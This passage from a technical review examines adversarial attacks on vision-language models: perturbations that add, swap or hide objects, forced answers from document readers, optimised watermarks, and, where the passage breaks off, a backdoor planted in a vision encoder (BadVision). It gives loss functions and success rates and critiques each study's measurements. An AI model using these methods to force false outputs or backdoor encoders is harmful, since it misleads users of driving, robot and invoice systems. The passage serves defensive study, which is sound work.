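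Two features of the tests may have inflated the planning results. The instructions in the robot test mention the target object, and a model told about a cup may act as if there were one even when the image is clean. The paper gives no success rate for clean images, but the older attacks failed, which suggests that this effect is small. The targets in the driving test were common road objects such as pedestrians and vehicles, which a model might expect at an intersection anyway.

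The attack also has to alter the digital image between the camera and the model, for example by intercepting network traffic. Printed patches could work through the camera, but *ADVEDM* leaves them to future research.

### Changing one object through value features

*V-Attack* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes a model mistake an object already in the image for another, such as a banana for an apple. It needs only the names of the two objects and no reference picture.

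The method relies on the value vectors in the attention mechanism. Each token $j$ has one, $v_j$, which holds what it passes on. With attention weights $a_{ij}$, the output for token $i$ is the weighted sum

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

so the output for a patch mixes in content from the rest of the image. After many layers, the features of a patch on a dog also reflect the grass and the sky. The value vectors in the encoder's last layer have not yet gone through the final round of mixing. Nie and colleagues found that they also carry less of the signal that represents the image as a whole. In one picture, the best match between a patch and the word "dog" had a similarity of 0.28 with value vectors and 0.22 with ordinary patch features. The value vectors also marked out the animal's position much more clearly.

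The attack first refines the value vectors with an extra round of attention among themselves. It then compares each of them with the source word and selects those above the midpoint between the highest and lowest similarity. If similarities run from 0.03 to 0.33, it selects every patch above 0.18. For this set $A$, it maximises

$$\sum_{i\in A}\Big[\cos(\tilde v_i,\ t_{\text{target}}) - \cos(\tilde v_i,\ t_{\text{source}})\Big]$$

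where $\tilde v_i$ is the refined vector and $t$ is the encoder's vector for a word. The main version adds this up over several CLIP encoders, and uses a budget of 16/255. Selecting the patches matters a great deal. Without that step, the score on questions to DeepSeek-VL, an open model, fell from 0.636 to 0.463.

For 300 MSCOCO photographs, GPT-4o picked a prominent object (the source) and a replacement from the same broad category (the target), such as a dog and a raccoon. The models under attack then wrote a one-sentence caption and answered three questions that referred to the object without naming it. An answer scored 1 if it mentioned the target but not the source, 0 if the reverse, and 0.5 if it mentioned both or neither.

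Nie and colleagues call the average score the attack success rate, but it isn't the share of attacks that succeeded. An answer that mentions neither object scores 0.5, so an attack that only made the object unrecognisable could average 0.5 without producing the target. For an average score $S$, the share of full replacements can range from $2S-1$ (or zero, if that is negative) to $S$. The last column gives this range for captions.

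| Model | Score, captions | Score, questions | Captions with full replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.504 | 0.453 | 1–50% |
| InternVL | 0.536 | 0.555 | 7–54% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.560 | 0.636 | 12–56% |
| GPT-4o | 0.668 | 0.597 | 34–67% |
| GPT-5 | 0.534 | 0.405 | 7–53% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.453 | 0.440 | 0–45% |
| Claude 4 | 0.263 | 0.217 | 0–26% |

The GPT-4o result is the strongest, since at least a third of its captions must have named the target and not the source. V-Attack also scored well above earlier attacks, averaging 0.567 on captions across the first four models, compared with 0.450 for M-Attack. The weakest attacks scored around 0.04, so clean images would probably score close to zero.

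The scoring rule does not cover the rest of the answer. Printed examples look precise, such as a GPT-4o caption that places an apple next to a black office telephone, but there is no figure to compare with the 71.6% of objects that survived ADVEDM-A. No one has compared the two methods directly, and they differ on whether a word is a good enough target for image features. V-Attack may work with a word as its target because it changes value vectors, or because turning a dog into a raccoon is easier than creating a cup on an empty desk.

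### Colour, count and state

There is little evidence on attacks that target attributes. Human experts found wrong attributes among the errors caused by the attention-sink attack, but that attack did not target a particular error. ADVEDM covers only whether an object is present, and leaves positions and relations to later work. V-Attack could in principle take "red car" and "blue car" as its two texts, but its tests did not include such pairs because the instructions to GPT-4o required a different object and rejected minor variations.

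A convincing experiment would try to change one attribute, such as making the model report an open door as closed, and check that the model still recognised the door and everything around it. Without such a test, it is uncertain whether a small perturbation can change an attribute as reliably as it can add an object. A successful object attack doesn't settle this, because it can use all the features that distinguish a cup from a desk, whereas two cars of different colours share most of their features.

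### Text that is not on the page

A typographic attack adds visible words to an image, whereas a perturbation can make a model report words or figures that nobody could find on the page. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) notes that CLIP and SigLIP are known to be vulnerable to typographic attacks. If someone puts a card with the word "fork" beside a plate, a model that reads the word is correct, but one that reports an actual fork has hallucinated an object. Telling the encoder to ignore text can help against the card, but a perturbation adds no visible text to ignore.

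Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfeit Answers*, attacked two small models that answer questions about documents, Pix2Struct and Donut. They used 1,000 invoices with five questions each and an output-space attack that requires the model's weights and the exact question. For Donut, the usual loss stalled, so they replaced it with

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_k z_t[k] - z_t[y^*_t]\Big)$$

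where $z_t[k]$ is the model's score for token $k$ at step $t$ and $y^*_t$ is the target token. A term drops to zero as soon as the target token has the highest score, so the attack spends its effort on tokens that are still wrong.

Changing the whole page for one question made Pix2Struct give the exact target answer in nearly 100% of cases, with changes of up to 8/255, and Donut in just under 80%, with changes of up to 32/255. When changes of up to 96/255 were confined to a small square in the corner, success stayed near 100% for Pix2Struct but fell below 20% for Donut. Forcing two answers at once almost never worked on Donut. The perturbed files were saved and reloaded into unmodified copies of the models, so the attack survived normal preprocessing.

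These rates are high, but the target answers were "No Answer", "Unclear", "Retry", "Try later" and "I won't tell you", not false figures. Pintore and colleagues write that the method extends to any string, including payment amounts, which is plausible for an output-space attack but untested. The experiment shows that an attacker can control the model's answer, but not that the model misread the invoice.

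Han, Dang and colleagues (*When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, October 2026) tested larger models with a different kind of perturbation. They printed the word "confidential" repeatedly across each page as a faint diagonal watermark, then optimised only the pixels inside its letters, about 8% of the page. The loss uses no question or target answer; it pushes the page's visual tokens away from their clean values, with extra weight on the groups of tokens that have changed least. Pixel values in the letters may change by up to half the brightness range, far more than in most attacks, but the watermark is visible anyway.

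The main test uses 5,349 questions about 1,285 pages from DocVQA, a standard benchmark for answering questions about documents. An attack succeeds if a model that answered correctly on the clean page no longer does so on the altered page.

| Page | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary watermark | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| Watermark with random noise | 5.2% | 8.3% |
| Optimised watermark | 96.8% | 71.9% |

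The control is an ordinary watermark with the same letters in the same places, so neither the word nor the area it covers can explain the difference. Fifteen volunteers judged the document's text fully readable in about 98% of ratings, with or without the optimisation. The attack reached 99% on Qwen2.5-VL even when almost all of the watermark lay on the background instead of the text.

It is less clear how many of these failures are text hallucinations, because the success rate combines wrong values, irrelevant answers and missing answers. In one clear case, Qwen2.5-VL answered "100,000,000 pounds" where the page gave 26,761. Han and colleagues also tested MinerU2.5, a model that converts pages to structured text. The attack made nearly all of its output wrong, but it read the attacked text almost perfectly when given the page layout from the clean version. MinerU2.5 had mostly failed to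 locate the text, and it found no content on 37 of 200 pages.

The watermark attack also often fails when pages are resized or the watermark was made for a different model. Shrinking pages to at most 1,280 pixels a side cut its success on Qwen2.5-VL from 98% to 17%. When Han and colleagues optimised the watermark for several sizes, it succeeded 33% of the time after the same shrinking. Watermarks made for InternVL2.5 succeeded on 11% of questions to Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 5% for an ordinary watermark.

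Evidence from black-box attacks on text is weaker still. *Skeletonization-Based Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision Language Model's Mathematical Text Recognition* (2026) reports a trial of perturbed formula images on ChatGPT, among other tests. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, attacked DeepSeek-OCR, an open model for reading documents, using only the text it returned. Their method makes random changes to the whole page, compares the resulting transcriptions and adjusts the page in the direction that seems to help, using up to 181 queries per page. At 8/255, none of nine English pages met their strict threshold of a transcription almost entirely different from the original. On one demonstration page outside the formal test, the model fell into a loop, and its output grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters. Attempts to insert chosen text failed.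 The transcriptions of Chinese pages didn't change, and on another demonstration page the output shrank by almost three quarters but never included the requested phrase.

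## Hiding an object, and what the model invents in its place

Some attacks make a model overlook an object in the picture. Some tests count this as hallucination, although it seems like the opposite. Hiding one object can also lead the model to name another that was never there.

### Denying what is there

The Vision-language model Manipulation Attack (VMA), which appeared at NeurIPS 2025, is an output-space attack that aims to make the model give an exact answer to a chosen question. It speeds up the search for the perturbation with momentum, which carries part of each earlier step into the next, and a differentiable transformation, which gradients can pass through. Together, they raised the attack's success rate on the open model Phi-3 from 71% to 96% and cut the average number of iterations from 104 to 26.

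VMA's hallucination test used 518 images from POPE, each paired with a question about whether the first object in the image's list of labels was present. The object was always present, so a "no" counted as a hallucination. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Model | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.34% | 100% | 98.28% | 97.26% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.69% | 100% | 99.83% | 99.83% |
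| Phi-3 | 6.69% | 99.83% | 99.49% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.86% | 98.97% | 99.66% | 99.49% |

(The rates fit a sample of 583 images better than one of 518, but the discrepancy hardly matters.) The model denied so few objects on clean images that natural error cannot explain the result. But the task is about as easy as an output-space attack can be, because the answer is one short word and the VMA paper reports that longer targets are harder to force. Every question was about an object that was present, so an attack that made the model say "no" to everything would score 100%. The test had no control questions to show whether the model still recognised the object.

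These denials are the reverse of reporting an absent object. Pushing a model towards "no" lowers its false-yes rate, and CHAIR does not penalise a caption for leaving an object out. VMA's success rates therefore don't measure how easily an attacker could make the same models report a fork on an empty table.

The VMA paper also gives three examples of transfer between prompts. Each uses an image perturbed at 16/255 to make LLaVA answer one question wrongly, then tests LLaVA with a related question about the same image. In the first, LLaVA answered "One World Trade Center" both when asked which skyscraper opened on Fifth Avenue in 1931 and when asked a differently worded question about a Midtown Manhattan landmark. In the second, it credited Vint Cerf with inventing the World Wide Web under both wordings. In the third, it named Joe Biden as the winner of the 2024 US election and as the president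 in 2025. LLaVA dates from 2023, so it might have given the Biden answers for a clean image too.

Three examples are too few to estimate a transfer rate. They also concern general knowledge, so none of them is a false report of what an image contains. It remains unknown whether a model that denies an object is present when asked one POPE question would still deny it if the question were reworded.

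### Suppressing one region

A concealment attack tries to remove the object from the model's features instead of forcing a particular answer. In *VIP*, Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025) propose this as a privacy tool. Someone could share a photograph that people can still interpret normally, but in which a model fails to notice a face, for example. The user draws a box around the sensitive region, and the attack limits how much information leaves the patches inside the box.

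It does so within the vision encoder. As explained for V-Attack, the attention output for a patch is a weighted sum of value vectors, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. A patch $j$ therefore contributes little to the others if they pay it little attention or if its value vector is short. VIP (Visual Information Protection) lowers both quantities for every patch in the region $R$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h}\left(\sum_{i}\sum_{j\in R} a^{(l,h)}_{ij} + \lambda\sum_{j\in R}\left\lVert v^{(l,h)}_j\right\rVert\right)$$

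The sums run over the first $L$ layers of the encoder and all their attention heads $h$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The attacker needs access to the encoder but not to the language model's internals. The optimisation runs for at most 1,500 steps and stops early once the model no longer detects the object.

The best value of $L$ depends on the model. One layer was enough for LLaVA-1.5, while InstructBLIP and BLIP-2 (with the Flan-T5 language model) needed 24 for the best balance between concealment and image quality. With 32 layers the attack mostly failed, and InstructBLIP still detected 79.1% of the objects. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues suggest that a token deep in the encoder no longer corresponds to one patch. Attention maps from BLIP-2 fit this explanation, since tokens attended mainly to themselves and their neighbours up to about layer 24 and more widely after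 that.

The test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the models detected every boxed object before the attack. The table shows how often the models still answered "yes" when asked about the object after the attack. PRM (Patch Representation Misalignment) is an older attack that pushes patch features away from their clean values. Here it was limited to the patches in the box.

| Model | PRM | VIP, attention only | VIP, attention and values |
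|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17.1% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 34.1% | 28.6% | 10.5% |
| BLIP-2 | 19.6% | 14.1% | 6.1% |

VIP hid the objects well when the size of the perturbation was unlimited. With a limit of 20/255, which is already larger than in most attacks on these models, InstructBLIP detected 39.6% of the objects and BLIP-2 detected 30.8%.

It is less clear how well VIP preserves the rest of the scene. The boxes covered 62–63% of the image on average, which often left little else to preserve. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues compared captions before and after the attack by the cosine similarity of their sentence vectors. With SBERT, one common text encoder, the average similarity was 0.51 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.30 for the other two models. A caption that loses its main subject should change, so a low score does not prove damage to the background. It also doesn't rule out that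 the model replaced the object with something else.

In one variant, the attack on LLaVA-1.5 shortened only the value vectors. The boxed regions looked blurred, and the model still said "yes" 58.3% of the time. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues read some of the captions and noticed that the model had replaced hidden objects with related ones, giving "hen and bird" and "lionfish and sea anemone" as examples. Calling a hen a bird is only vague, but confusing a lionfish with a sea anemone is an error. They did not count the substitutions, but took them as a sign that the model still partly understood the region.

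### Blaming the gap

Guesmi and Shafique (2026), in *Do Not Leave a Gap*, treat such replacements as a regular side effect of suppression. In one example, VIP hides a person on a park bench among pigeons. InstructBLIP no longer mentions the person, but it adds a fire hydrant and describes the scene as an abstract painting. In another, an underwater photograph of a coral reef is described as a fireworks display.

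The fire hydrant is an adversarially induced hallucination, although the attacker only wanted to remove an object. Guesmi and Shafique explain it in four steps:

1. The language model normally receives visual tokens that fit together as one scene.
2. Suppression weakens the tokens in one region so much that they no longer fit their surroundings.
3. This break in meaning passes through the projector to the language model.
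4. The language model treats the region as missing information and uses its language prior to infer what belongs there.

On this account, the object's absence alone does not cause the model to invent something. A picture of an empty bench has no person in it either, but its features are continuous, so there is no discontinuity for the model to fill. This can be tested, since the account predicts that an attack that hides the object but keeps the features continuous should cause far fewer inventions.

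### Making the region resemble its background

Guesmi and Shafique built such an attack, called Background-Consistent Re-encoding (BCR). It keeps the tokens of the hidden region active but changes the pixels until those tokens look like background. If the target is a fish in front of a reef, the fish's tokens should resemble the reef's.

BCR uses three losses on the encoder's features. The first matches overall statistics. With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of each feature, and $Z_R$ and $Z_B$ for the tokens in the region and the background,

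$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stat}} = \lVert\mu(Z_R)-\mu(Z_B)\rVert^2 + \lVert\sigma(Z_R)-\sigma(Z_B)\rVert^2$$

Matching averages is not enough, because a set of tokens can have the same mean and spread as the reef without any single token looking like reef. The second loss therefore works token by token. It rebuilds each token $z_i$ in the region as a weighted mix of background tokens, giving the most similar ones the most weight, and penalises the distance between the two:

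$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dict}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\Big\lVert z_i - \sum_{j\in B} w_{ij} z_j\Big\rVert^2, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k\in B}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

Here $B$ is the set of background tokens, and a small $\tau$ (0.07) concentrates the weight on the closest matches. The third loss penalises moving the background tokens away from their clean values. A further term keeps the pixel changes smooth. The attack needs white-box access, and its perturbation budget is 0.2, or 51/255.

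BCR acts on late layers of the encoder, roughly the 21st to the 25th. On InstructBLIP, it hid 91% of the objects when applied to late layers, compared with 41% for middle layers and 22% for the first four.

### Results against VIP

Guesmi and Shafique tested the same three models on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and on a set of MSCOCO photographs, which usually contain more objects. They used software to extract the objects named in each caption and computed three main measures:

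- Concealment is the share of images whose clean caption mentions the target and whose attacked caption does not.
- Preservation is the share of objects in the clean caption that also appear in the attacked one.
- Grounded hallucination is the share of objects in the attacked caption that are new and that GLIP, a detector that searches an image for objects named in text, cannot find.

| Dataset and model | VIP: concealed | VIP: preserved | VIP: hallucinated | BCR: concealed | BCR: preserved | BCR: hallucinated |
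|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, InstructBLIP | 93% | 57% | 43% | 92% | 81% | 19% |
| ImageNet, BLIP-2 | 96% | 59% | 41% | 95% | 83% | 17% |
| ImageNet, LLaVA-1.5 | 98% | 62% | 48% | 98% | 86% | 14% |
| MSCOCO, InstructBLIP | 80% | 42% | 58% | 89% | 77% | 23% |
| MSCOCO, BLIP-2 | 83% | 45% | 55% | 92% | 79% | 21% |
| MSCOCO, LLaVA-1.5 | 88% | 48% | 52% | 95% | 82% | 18% |

BCR hid about as many objects as VIP on ImageNet and more on MSCOCO, and its hallucination rate was lower by half to two thirds, or more, in every row. Simply masking the object gave hallucination rates of 45–59% on ImageNet and 59–63% on MSCOCO. When one picture of chickens by a fence was masked or blurred, the model reported dogs or cows.

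However, the hallucination figures have a serious problem. Across VIP, BCR, masking and PRM, preservation and hallucination add up to exactly 100% in 23 of 24 cases, and the one exception is a VIP row. The definitions don't require this. If a clean caption names a person, pigeons and a bench, and an ideal attack removes only the person, preservation is 67% and hallucination is 0%. The two would add up to 100% only if the new caption named something else, such as a fire hydrant, in the person's place.

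The table's hallucination column is probably largely the preservation column subtracted from 100%. If so, it counts lost objects as hallucinations and gives no separate evidence of invented objects. Taken literally, the table would mean that captions under BCR replaced almost every lost object with an invented one, which is the opposite of what Guesmi and Shafique claim. In the paper's test of BCR's components, the two measures do not add up to 100%, and the hallucination rate for InstructBLIP goes as low as 8%, compared with 19% in the main results. Guesmi and Shafique do not explain the difference.

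The preservation figures are also hard to interpret. Guesmi and Shafique say these cover only the objects other than the target, but the formula includes the target, so hiding it lowers the score. For LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet, 98% concealment and 86% preservation are possible together only if the captions name an average of about seven or more objects.

### Whether the comparison isolates the cause

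Even with accurate figures, the comparison would not show that a gap in the features causes the inventions, because BCR and VIP differ in other ways. BCR has a loss that protects the background, which VIP lacks, and it changed the images less (average SSIM of 0.94–0.96, compared with 0.65–0.80 for VIP). A fireworks display in place of a coral reef looks more like the result of damage to the whole scene than of filling in one missing region. Adding the background loss to VIP would help to separate these two explanations.

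Guesmi and Shafique may also have tested VIP under unfavourable conditions. They applied their budget of 0.2 to every method, and their image-quality scores for VIP on BLIP-2 equal those that Brachemi Meftah and colleagues reported at that limit. In the VIP team's tests, BLIP-2's captions were less similar to the originals under this limit (an SBERT similarity of 0.18) than without a limit (0.30). Guesmi and Shafique's measure of caption change implies a similarity of 0.68 for the same model and attack, so the two teams' measurements do not agree well either.

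GLIP may also introduce bias because it searches the attacked image, not the clean one. If heavy perturbation makes real objects harder for GLIP to find, a correct new detail in a caption is more likely to count as a hallucination under VIP than under BCR. The evaluation also lacks a comparison with random noise, and at 51/255, noise alone might change many captions.

Guesmi and Shafique also did not directly measure the quantity their explanation depends on, which is how abruptly the features change at the edge of the hidden region. Nor did they test whether images with a sharper break produce more hallucinations. When they removed either of the two losses that make the region resemble the background, the hallucination rate rose substantially. This is the best support for their view, because the rest of the attack stayed the same. But the result comes from one model, and removing a loss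 also changes how well the object is hidden.

The test of different layers is less favourable. As BCR moved from early to late layers, the hallucination rate rose from 7% to 18%, although the paper's caption describes it as falling. The rate rose more slowly than the share of hidden objects, so continuity may still help, but it did not prevent invention. In the printed example of the reef photograph, BCR made InstructBLIP report a sea urchin in place of the hidden object. Guesmi and Shafique call this a substitution that fits the scene and count it in BCR's favour. If the picture contains no sea urchin, this is an object hallucination by the usual definition, and because it is plausible, a reader is less likely to notice it than the fireworks.

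The BCR paper acknowledges that the attack sometimes turns small objects into related ones, and that repeated yes-or-no questions may still reveal an object it hid. Its main results rely on captions alone, and a model that leaves a person out of its description may still say "yes" when asked whether there is one. The doubt about VMA is the reverse, because its test asked only yes-or-no questions. PA-Attack made Qwen3-VL name the source object less often, but its effect is also uncertain because the published rates do not show what the model named instead.

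The simplest test of Guesmi and Shafique's explanation would use a photograph from which an editor had removed the object and filled the space with realistic background. Because the image would be continuous, their explanation predicts few inventions. They mention this technique, called inpainting, but give no results for it. *Evaluating and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines a related question, whether models still report objects that are no longer in the image. Using inpainted images as a control, alongside VIP and BCR on the same photographs, would separate the effect of the object's absence from the effect of a gap in the image.

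## Whether the attacks work through language priors

Most research on natural hallucination blames the language prior, so it is tempting to explain adversarially induced hallucination in the same way. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Models have strong expectations about which objects occur together.
2. When the visual evidence is weaker, answers depend more on those expectations.
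3. A perturbation weakens or misdirects the visual evidence.
4. The false content in the answer therefore comes from the language prior.

The phrase "weakens or misdirects" covers two mechanisms that differ in whether they depend on a language prior. Suppose an attack on a photograph of a dog makes a model report a cat. If the perturbation only made the dog harder to recognise, the prior is the most likely source of the cat. But if the perturbation added cat-like features to the model's representation of the image, those features can explain the report without the prior.

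The difference can be written down. For a false claim $c$, such as "there is a cat",

$$\log P(c \mid x+\delta, q) = \log P(c \mid q) + \log \frac{P(c \mid x+\delta, q)}{P(c \mid q)}$$

The first term on the right is the prior, which is what the model would answer without an image. A perturbation cannot change it, because the weights and the question stay the same. The second term is the image's contribution. An attack that only weakens the evidence moves this term towards zero, so the probability of a cat moves towards its value without an image. If the probability rises far above that value, the image must be adding evidence for a cat.

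A model may infer that a fork is present because it has correctly recognised a plate. This inference depends on the image, so it belongs to the second term, but it also reflects the learned co-occurrence of plates and forks. A high second term therefore does not prove that the visual features are false.

### Expectations about objects

The first premise has good support. Li and colleagues found that more than half of the objects hallucinated in pictures with dining tables were ones that often accompany them. *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an expectation about a number. LLaVA-1.5-13B answers "seven" whether or not it receives the accompanying picture, which shows Snow White with six dwarfs.

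These results show that language priors cause some errors on unaltered images, but not how much they contribute to errors when an attacker has optimised the pixels.

### Noise and the pull of the prior

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) provide the main evidence that models rely more on the language prior when visual information is weak. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, they added Gaussian noise to images in small steps and tracked how the answers changed. One image showed a black banana among other fruit. As the noise increased, the probability of "black" fell, and the model came to favour "yellow" and "green", the usual colours of bananas.

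They then checked which objects the models hallucinated in noisy MSCOCO photographs. The models more often hallucinated objects that are common in the collection and three objects that often accompany dining tables. This is better evidence for language priors than a fall in accuracy, because it concerns the content of the errors. If noise merely confused the models, we would not expect the errors to favour objects that often appear with those in the picture.

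Visual contrastive decoding, or VCD, uses this pattern to reduce hallucination. The model processes the original image $x$ and a noisy copy $x'$, and the method subtracts part of the second result from the first:

$$p_{\text{vcd}}(y) = \mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\mathrm{logit}(y \mid x, q) - \alpha\,\mathrm{logit}(y \mid x', q)\big]$$

A logit is the score that the model gives a token before it converts scores to probabilities. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, as in the main tests, and "plate" has a logit of 6 with the clean image and 3 with the noisy one, while "fork" has 5 with both. VCD raises the score of "plate" to 9 and leaves "fork" at 5, so the gap grows from 1 to 4. VCD also removes any token whose probability on the clean image is less than a tenth of the most likely token's, since the subtraction could otherwise favor implausible tokens.

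VCD improved accuracy and F1 on POPE for all three models in the test, but the improvement did not always come from fewer invented objects. The published precision and recall on the adversarial MSCOCO questions imply these false-yes rates:

| Model | Ordinary sampling | VCD |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 14.8% | 21.5% |
| Qwen-VL | 8.1% | 13.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 27.3% | 20.3% |

Only InstructBLIP reported fewer absent objects. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL gained because they denied fewer present ones.

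The table also suggests that noise made LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL less likely to report many absent objects, even though the questions were about objects that often appear with those in the picture. If $d$ is the log-odds of "yes" on the clean image and $d'$ on the noisy one, VCD with $\alpha = 1$ changes the log-odds from $d$ to $d + (d - d')$. This raises them only when $d'$ is lower than $d$, meaning that noise made "yes" less likely. The second premise may hold for free descriptions and fail for yes-or-no questions, where the model's bias toward "yes" or "no" can outweigh its priors about objects.

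The amount of noise is another reason for caution. The picture loses its recognisable features as the noise steps accumulate, whereas attackers try to keep their changes inconspicuous. Random noise of the same size as the attention-sink attack had no consistent effect on hallucination rates. If perturbations of that size weaken the visual evidence, they do so because they are optimised, and optimised perturbations can also have other effects.

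### The origin of natural errors

Three studies from 2026 investigate which part of the model natural hallucinations come from. None is conclusive, but their methods show what an equivalent study of attacked images would need.

Ren and colleagues argue that the language model is responsible for the errors. They took the questions that LLaVA-1.5 answered wrongly in POPE's random version and tested its vision encoder, CLIP, alone on the same images. They measured the similarity between each image and the phrase "A photo of a [object]", and counted a high similarity as a "yes". CLIP was right in 83.0% of these cases. They conclude that the encoder usually had the correct information and that the error arose later.

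The other scores in the same test undermine this conclusion. CLIP's precision was 83.7% and its recall 98.3%, which together imply that about 82% of the questions concerned objects that were present but for which LLaVA-1.5 had answered "no". Always answering "yes" would have been right about 82% of the time, almost as often as CLIP was. On the remaining questions, where LLaVA-1.5 had reported an absent object, CLIP made the same mistake about 85% of the time. For object hallucination in the strict sense, the experiment supports a fault in the encoder more than a fault in the language model. That support is weak, because a low similarity threshold would make CLIP answer "yes" to nearly everything.

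In a second test, Ren and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5's output probabilities with and without the image using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The divergence averaged 1.20 when the model answered correctly and 0.46 when it hallucinated. Ren and colleagues take the smaller figure as a sign that the language prior dominated the wrong answers.

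Uncertainty could produce the same result. Suppose that without an image a model is evenly split between "yes" and "no". A 95% confident answer then diverges from this prior by 0.49, and a 60% confident answer by 0.02. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so their wrong answers would be closer to the prior even if the prior had no influence on them.

NoLan, the decoding method based on these findings, resembles VCD but subtracts the logits for the question alone:

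$$p_{\text{nolan}}(y) = \mathrm{softmax}\big[\mathrm{logit}(y \mid x, q) + \alpha\big(\mathrm{logit}(y \mid x, q) - \mathrm{logit}(y \mid q)\big)\big]$$

In its simpler version, $\alpha$ is 1, and in the other it increases as the two distributions become more alike. Ren and colleagues report accuracy gains on POPE of up to 6.45 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 7.21 for Qwen-VL-7B. Most of the errors they analysed were denials, so these gains do not necessarily mean that the models invented fewer objects. The subtraction is still useful for studying attacks because it measures the image's contribution directly.

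Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, looked inside five models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, with a technique called activation patching. They ran a model on an image and a question, then ran it again with so much noise on the visual tokens that its accuracy fell to chance. In a third run, also with noise, they restored the output of one component to its value from the clean run. A component here is the attention part or the feed-forward part of one layer. Its effect is the amount by which restoring it favours the correct answer:

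$$\mathrm{IE} = \Delta_{\text{restored}} - \Delta_{\text{noisy}}, \qquad \Delta = \mathrm{logit}(\text{correct}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{incorrect})$$

They compared these effects between correct answers and hallucinations on 1,000 questions from POPE's adversarial version. Components with larger effects on correct answers form what they call the visual grounding pathway, and those with larger effects during hallucination form the hallucination pathway. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the grounding pathway had 14 components and the hallucination pathway had 12. Across the five models, the hallucination components lay mostly in the early layers and at the two ends of the network, while the grounding components lay in the middle and later layers.

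To test whether the hallucination pathway causes errors, Liu and colleagues reduced the output of its components to a quarter of normal in Qwen3-VL-8B and to half in the other models. Hallucination fell by 40% to 76%, and accuracy by no more than two percentage points. Reducing the output of randomly chosen components did not help. Switching off the grounding pathway reduced accuracy to chance. The smallest reduction in hallucination was in LLaVA-v1.6-7B, from 5.0% to 3.0% of the test questions, a difference of eight answers if the rate covers all 400 questions. This reduction required selecting the ten strongest components.

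The same intervention reduced relation hallucination by 36% to 47% in three of the models but had little effect on attribute hallucination in most of them. Liu and colleagues suggest that wrong relations, like absent objects, come mainly from priors, and that wrong attributes may come from imprecise visual features.

Liu and colleagues also found that the grounding pathway changes direction when a model hallucinates. Of the effects of the model's grounding components, 61–83% favoured the correct answer when it answered correctly, but only 21–33% did when it hallucinated. They conclude that the language prior has redirected what the grounding components represent in these cases, and that the visual evidence is not missing or weak.

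However, the change of direction follows largely from how they measured it. In a hallucination, the clean run itself leads to the wrong answer, so restoring any component that contributes to that run will tend to favour the wrong answer. The clean and noisy runs have the same question and weights and differ only in their visual tokens, so whatever pushes the restored run towards the false answer must depend on the image. The experiment does not distinguish between a correctly recognised table that suggests a chair, as Liu and colleagues' account requires, and false chair-like features from the encoder.

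Xu and colleagues favour the encoder as the explanation, at least for short answers. They found that the similarity between image and text vectors in LLaVA-1.5 averaged 0.158 for correct answers and −0.122 for hallucinations. They also made heat maps of the image regions that influenced 500 hallucinations and 500 correct answers. When the object was present, the maps for wrong answers were more spread out than those for correct ones, with 5.1% higher entropy. When the object was absent, they were more concentrated, with 6.2% lower entropy, as if one region had triggered the false "yes".

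A concentrated map suggests that something in the picture caused the answer, so the model probably did not ignore the image. But the cause could still be a related object, such as a table that made the model expect a chair.

Xu and colleagues then found that noise, lower resolution and a weaker encoder reduced average accuracy on POPE from 84.2% to between 73.9% and 82.2%, while a stronger encoder raised it to 86.4%. They took this as evidence that visual features cause hallucination. Leng and colleagues also found that noise lowered accuracy on POPE, but they took it as evidence for priors. A fall in accuracy fits both explanations, since poor features and a strong prior can produce the same wrong answer. Only the content of the errors can distinguish the two, and Xu and colleagues did not report whether noise made the models favour expected objects.

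Xu and colleagues used perturbed images in part of their study, which is the closest any of the three studies comes to the question of attacks. Small pixel changes made with PGD turned correct yes-or-no answers into hallucinations. They infer that the visual features lie close to a boundary between correct and false answers. But a strong prior can also bring an answer close to that boundary, as in the earlier example of the fork on a laid table, and the changed answers don't show whether the prior or the features put them there.

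### False features, faithfully reported

The rival view is that the attack makes the encoder produce false features, which the language model describes as it would any others. On this view, when a model reports a cat that isn't in the image, its language model is correctly describing the features it received, and the language prior contributes no more than it does to any other description.

In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tested a similar case with BadVision, a method that puts a backdoor into the vision encoder only. A backdoor is a hidden change to a model's weights that has no visible effect until a particular signal, the trigger, appears in the input. Because many developers build on the same public encoders, a compromised one could end up in many systems.

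The trigger is a faint perturbation that works on any image. Liu and Zhang first optimise it against the original encoder, so that images carrying it already produce features somewhat like those of a chosen target image. They then adjust the encoder's weights to complete the match:

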